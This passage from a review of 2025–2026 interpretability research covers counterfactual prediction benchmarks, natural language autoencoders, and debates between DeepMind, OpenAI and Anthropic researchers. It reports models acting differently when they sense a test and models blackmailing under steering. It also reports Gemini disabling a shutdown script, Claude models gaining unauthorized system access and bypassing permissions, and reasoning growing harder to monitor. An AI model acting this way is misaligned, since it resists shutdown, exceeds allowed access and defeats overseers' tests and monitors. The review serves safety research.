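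When no link was stated, the predictor often decided that there was none. When the NLA changed the predictor's answer, the change was toward "no effect" more than 80 percent of the time. The predictor's accuracy on false claims rose from 74 to 81 percent, while its accuracy on true claims fell from 73 to 63 percent.

This may also be why the same tools do better in auditing games. If a model has a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor can already read, so the predictor has to identify which of the many parts of the prompt mattered.

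*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a reason to expect this gap from NLAs. A description must distinguish an activation from others to allow its reconstruction, but it doesn't have to explain what the activation does.

The link might also be missing from the activations themselves. An activation comes from one run on one prompt, while the model's response to a different prompt also depends on its weights. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give some evidence for this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose the wrong option, a judge had to tell from the NLA's output whether the mark was responsible. An improved NLA, which drew on several layers and earlier tokens, did better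 than the original on most of their tests but not on this one. Training beyond the first 100 steps also didn't help on this test.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Their result doesn't settle the question, because training still mainly rewarded the improved NLA for reconstructing the activation at a single layer. The NLA could omit information that the activation contains but that doesn't help with reconstruction.

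### What a read-only test leaves out

The predictor could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues needed this rule because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment instead of predicting its result, and one that could edit activations would come close to doing so. But the rule excludes steering and ablation, which have supplied much of the best causal evidence in interpretability. The null result therefore applies to reading activations and provides little evidence about methods that intervene on them. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) argues in response that activation-based methods can still add to a model's written reasoning by finding the internal representations through which a change in the input takes effect, though its evidence comes from a single setting.

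It is also unclear how much a tool could have improved the predictions. An AUC of 0.81 means that the predictor misranks about one pair of claims in five, but some of those claims may be impossible to get right without running the edit. Another experiment in the study shows that at least a little improvement was possible. The team trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would affect their own behavior, and on the unfiltered claims they beat Opus reading the same transcripts by 0.015 and 0.033. They had probably just learned what such models tend to do, since Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior as well as Qwen3-8B did.

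Some of the behaviors may involve little internal processing for a tool to detect. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the team moved the show from the top of the list to the end, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30. One reader suggested that lists of shows in the training data may usually start with the best one. If Qwen has only learned that pattern, its activations might not contain anything that looks like a reason for choosing the show.

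### Why test a question that anyone can answer?

People don't need an interpretability tool to find out whether renaming a parameter fixes an error, because running the edit is easier and more reliable. Predicting the result is therefore a proxy for the uses people care about.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is largely unavoidable. Developers most need these tools for questions they can't check in any other way, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested, so they can't use those questions to measure a tool's reliability. The best substitute is to ask the same kind of question, why a model did something odd, in cases where an experiment can supply the answer. Good results there give people more reason to trust a tool elsewhere, and a tool that can't identify simple causes is less likely to identify complicated ones.

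The phrase "of the same form" is the weak point. CHIVE keeps only behaviors whose cause an agent could isolate by editing the prompt, the ones for which interpretability is least needed. Most are also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly, which might make that representation easier for a tool to find.

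Samuel Marks, a coauthor, commented on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the study. He thought that the test was fair, that the tools could plausibly have helped, and that their failure counted against them. But this was never the setting where he was most optimistic about interpretability. He expects more from it where experiments on the prompt are impractical. For example, to learn whether a model refrained from killing someone only because it suspected a test, researchers would need a convincing scenario in which it could kill someone, which is very hard to build.

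The result still matters for such cases, because claims about what a model believed often imply a prediction about what it would have done had it believed something else. For example, Anthropic's published safety reports include a statement that a model viewed its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate, and the tools gave no uplift on causal claims of this kind. The reports also mostly lack a comparison with someone who only reads the transcript, so it is hard to know how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

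### Finding hypotheses or choosing between them

Defenders of these tools often say they are for generating hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way. CHIVE supplies the hypothesis and only requires judging whether it is right, so it would not measure a tool's main benefit.

Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behavior:

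- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.
- The same model reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged tool had returned 492. It had worked out the answer for itself before calling the tool.
- A model writing a couplet had already chosen a rhyme for the second line by the end of the first.
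- A model kept stating a wrong answer although its own reasoning had reached the right one. It had memorized the problem with the wrong answer in training.

They described each behavior without the cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses, ten times each. The figures show in how many of the ten attempts the right cause came first, or among the first three:

| Behavior | Opus 4.1: first | Opus 4.1: top three | Opus 4.5: first | Opus 4.5: top three |
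|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignored tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

So a language model with no access to activations could usually have proposed the same hypothesis. Both models finished training before the NLA paper appeared, so they can't have learned the answers from it. But the rhyme example comes from research published in 2025, which Opus 4.5 may have seen. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes and might have unintentionally made them easier to guess. The result is a useful challenge to the defense, but four cases aren't strong evidence that NLAs never suggest anything new.

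Karvonen and colleagues go further and expect that a leading model could nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. They didn't test this. If it is true, the hard part is identifying the right guess. An agent can do that for a coding mistake by running experiments, for about two dollars per investigation. But if no prompt edit can isolate a suspected motive, a hundred guesses are of little use without some other way to choose between them.

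The defense is stronger when nobody has noticed a behavior to explain. An auditor might run an NLA over thousands of transcripts and read only the ones for which it gives strange output, or use an NLA to look for a planted behavior without knowing what that behavior is. Karvonen and colleagues accept that these are real uses, and CHIVE doesn't test them.

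## December 2025 to December 2026: what should count as success

The null result of Karvonen and colleagues is discouraging for anyone who wants interpretability tools to explain why a model did something. It matters less to people trying to keep a model from detecting that it is being tested, or to fully explain a small network. Between December 2025 and December 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each set out what they now want from the field.

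### Usefulness on a chosen task

Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research in March 2025. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, gave up complete reverse-engineering as the team's goal. They want to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, and want their work to be useful within about ten years. They choose problems where experience with model internals gives them an advantage over other safety researchers.

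One of their main examples comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0 percent because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. More realistic tests would also have helped, but they are very hard to write.

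Nanda and colleagues call the real goal of a project its *North Star*, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can study future models yet, so researchers work on a *proxy task* they can measure on a current model, such as suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is good if success on it would persuade the researchers that they were closer to the North Star. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this requirement, since nobody knows what a lower but nonzero error would allow people to do. Nanda and colleagues think their 2024 SAE research went much more slowly than it could have because they measured progress by reconstruction error.

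A proxy task can also be about understanding. Examples include finding a hidden goal that someone planted in a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior. Karvonen and colleagues later tested something close to the second.

The team allows open-ended exploration within limits. Researchers should start with something likely to matter for future systems, such as real cases of deception, rather than with GPT-2 Small. They should set a time limit in advance (the team aims for two weeks) and look for a task that confirms what they think they have learned. If they can't find one, they may extend the limit once. The confirmation shouldn't rest on interpretability concepts alone. Showing that a steering vector made from prompts about tests increases blackmail is better evidence than showing that an SAE latent has some effect and seems to represent test awareness.

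Lindsey, whose approach the post also describes, finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it blackmail anyone. A researcher who had optimized for fewer mentions of tests might have chosen one of those. Optimizing for more blackmail would have been worse, because the team wanted to measure the rate of misbehavior.

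Nanda and colleagues also advise trying the simplest methods first. In one of their experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script when it learned, while solving math problems, that it would shut down before finishing. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, and they stopped without examining any activations.

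The main objection to this approach is that it can reward methods that explain nothing. The best steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, SAEs did no better, and nobody had to know how the model recognizes a test. Nanda and colleagues count it as an advantage that a partial understanding was enough. But the 8 percent figure is informative only if steering stopped the model from recognizing the test without also worsening its behavior for some other reason. They describe ruling out such other reasons as a core difficulty, and doing so takes more understanding of the vector than the task itself requires.

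They also warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. They sensibly recommend continuing to look for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal, but this only catches the problems somebody thinks of.

### Full explanation

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's 2024 study of SAEs for GPT-4, defended the older goal the same month. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which presents Gao's own view rather than OpenAI's, argues that researchers should still try to understand completely how neural networks work. Someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until it runs can't predict when it will break again. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to break similarly when models change, and thinks people who know why a method works are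 more likely to see the failure coming.

Understanding a model should also help when its behavior fits several explanations, for instance when the model may only be pretending to share its developers' goals. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives a little information and may mislead. A debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

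Gao proposes two broad measures of progress:

- **Feature quality.** Researchers explain in words when each feature is active, predict the activations from those explanations, and put the predictions into the model. It should work as well as before.
- **Circuit faithfulness.** A circuit should survive causal scrubbing, or a better test of the same kind, without any loss of performance.

Gao writes that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest versions of such tests. Researchers therefore have to use weaker versions and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. The research group EleutherAI has tried running a model on activations predicted from SAE labels. This comes close to the first test, but even perfect labels wouldn't make up for the SAE's reconstruction error.

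Gao's main evidence of progress is a project on sparse circuits. Gao and others at OpenAI trained new language models with sparse weights, then pruned each model to the parts needed for one simple behavior and replaced everything else with its average activation. The resulting explanations contain only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The 2022 circuit for sentences about Mary and John, a behavior of roughly similar complexity, had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 channels. The new test was also somewhat stricter, because it used averages over all the training text instead of over similar sentences.

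However, these models were designed to be easier to explain. Gao accepts that this complicates the comparison, and that randomly picked neurons in them are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. The hope is that such work will lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and that studying it will show researchers how to do the same for larger ones.

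A commenter on Gao's post objected that nobody could ever check a full explanation, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Backup components make this hard in practice. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads in GPT-2 that copy a name, other heads took over. The commenter still wanted most of the research Gao favors to continue.

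Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that researchers can measure progress toward it without a precise definition. That is a good answer to the charge that the goal is too vague to guide research. It doesn't solve the problem of checking explanations, though, because incompatible explanations can pass the same test perfectly, as Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR network. Every test also uses a particular set of inputs, so if a model misbehaves only in rare circumstances, an explanation can score perfectly on ordinary text and still omit the cause of the misbehavior.

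Much of the disagreement is about time. Nanda and colleagues think artificial general intelligence could arrive within two to five years, and they especially value work that would be useful by then. They don't want ambitious research to stop, but they think it should also show its value on tasks. Another commenter on Gao's post thought a research program should count as promising if it could produce meaningful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

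### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued the ambitious goal. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalize.

Reading a model's written reasoning, the method that worked on Gemini, may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, developers will need ways to monitor activations.

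Another reason is that Anthropic now has real incidents to investigate. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. It matters a lot whether a model believed the testers. Lindsey says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

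This makes Anthropic's standard more demanding than DeepMind's in one respect. An investigation into what a model believed is useful only if its conclusion is correct, while a steering vector can be useful even if nobody knows why it works.

According to Lindsey, it has been difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but translating activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts.

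Such checks are practical when an audit finds a few important cases. A monitor run on a very large number of conversations will raise too many alarms to test each one experimentally. Its developers would have to measure its accuracy on cases where they have established the answer another way, and those cases may not resemble the ones they most want to catch.

### Are neurons already interpretable?

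A recent claim from Goodfire shows how much the choice of standard matters. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on single neurons too soon. It attributes the apparent jumble in an early image classifier to the model's architecture and weak tools rather than superposition. In a model with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the broader argument a working hypothesis.

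Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the idea on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into functions. AI agents then wrote a short description of what the neuron does.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablate the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run | Loss rises by 2.9% |
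| Count each neuron's functions | Most have one, or one that matters far more than the rest |
| Predict from the description whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations from the description | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it |
| Write new text from the description | The neuron fires more strongly than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

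None of these results alone would satisfy Nanda and colleagues, because each is about neurons rather than a task people want done. Two weeks later, Anthropic published some evidence on such tasks from other open models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

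The steering result is the most impressive by this standard, since neurons need no extra training or labels. For detection, a trained classifier is still the better choice when labeled examples are available. The auditing result would be more persuasive if neurons also beat simple black-box tools such as text completion, which did best on AuditBench.

The simulation result counts for more under Gao's standard, since it resembles the proposed test of feature quality. But that result measures the damage from ablating a neuron and covers only strong activations. The full test would replace all the neurons' activations with simulated ones at once, so small errors could add up.

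The 2.9 percent increase in loss is also hard to interpret. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that an SAE could miss half or even 90 percent of a model's features and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. The same could be true of pruning. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 and no model could get below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. A 2.9 percent rise would then add 0.058 to the loss, increasing the avoidable part, 0.3, by nearly a fifth. Converting the increase into lost training compute, or testing the pruned model on difficult tasks, would show more clearly what the model had lost.

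Other studies support parts of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

They also describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B whose label misses what it does. The neuron adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about a password cracker called John the Ripper, but the automated description of when it fires leaves the name out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a similar problem with learned features. Two features both seemed to mean "green", but only one of them changed the model's answer about the color of grass when inhibited.

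Anthropic's researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out, from ten groups of similar-looking candidates, the feature that would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. It scored 0.355 when it also saw which output words each feature makes more likely and which later features it connects to. An investigator looking for the cause of an incident would therefore get little help from a description that only predicts when a neuron fires, even with 95 percent accuracy. The functions that Tigges and colleagues traced are more relevant because they include how later neurons use the output.

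The result may also depend on the kind of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of its work among many modules and uses only a few of them for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compared twelve models and found that units in this design tend to respond to one concept at a time, especially when the model uses fewer modules for each token. Goodfire's figures might therefore be worse for a model without such modules. Shone and Dunlap's work on Llama-3.1-8B, which has none, is some evidence that the idea applies more widely.

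On the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but asked which texts Goodfire had used and wanted to see the work repeated on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Such texts matter because people hope interpretability will warn them of behavior they haven't seen before. The critic also suggested checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. SAEs, activation oracles and NLAs had all failed a very similar test in August. Goodfire's description scores don't address this question, because they measure how well a description predicts a neuron's activity, and someone reading the prompt might predict the model's answer just as well without the description.
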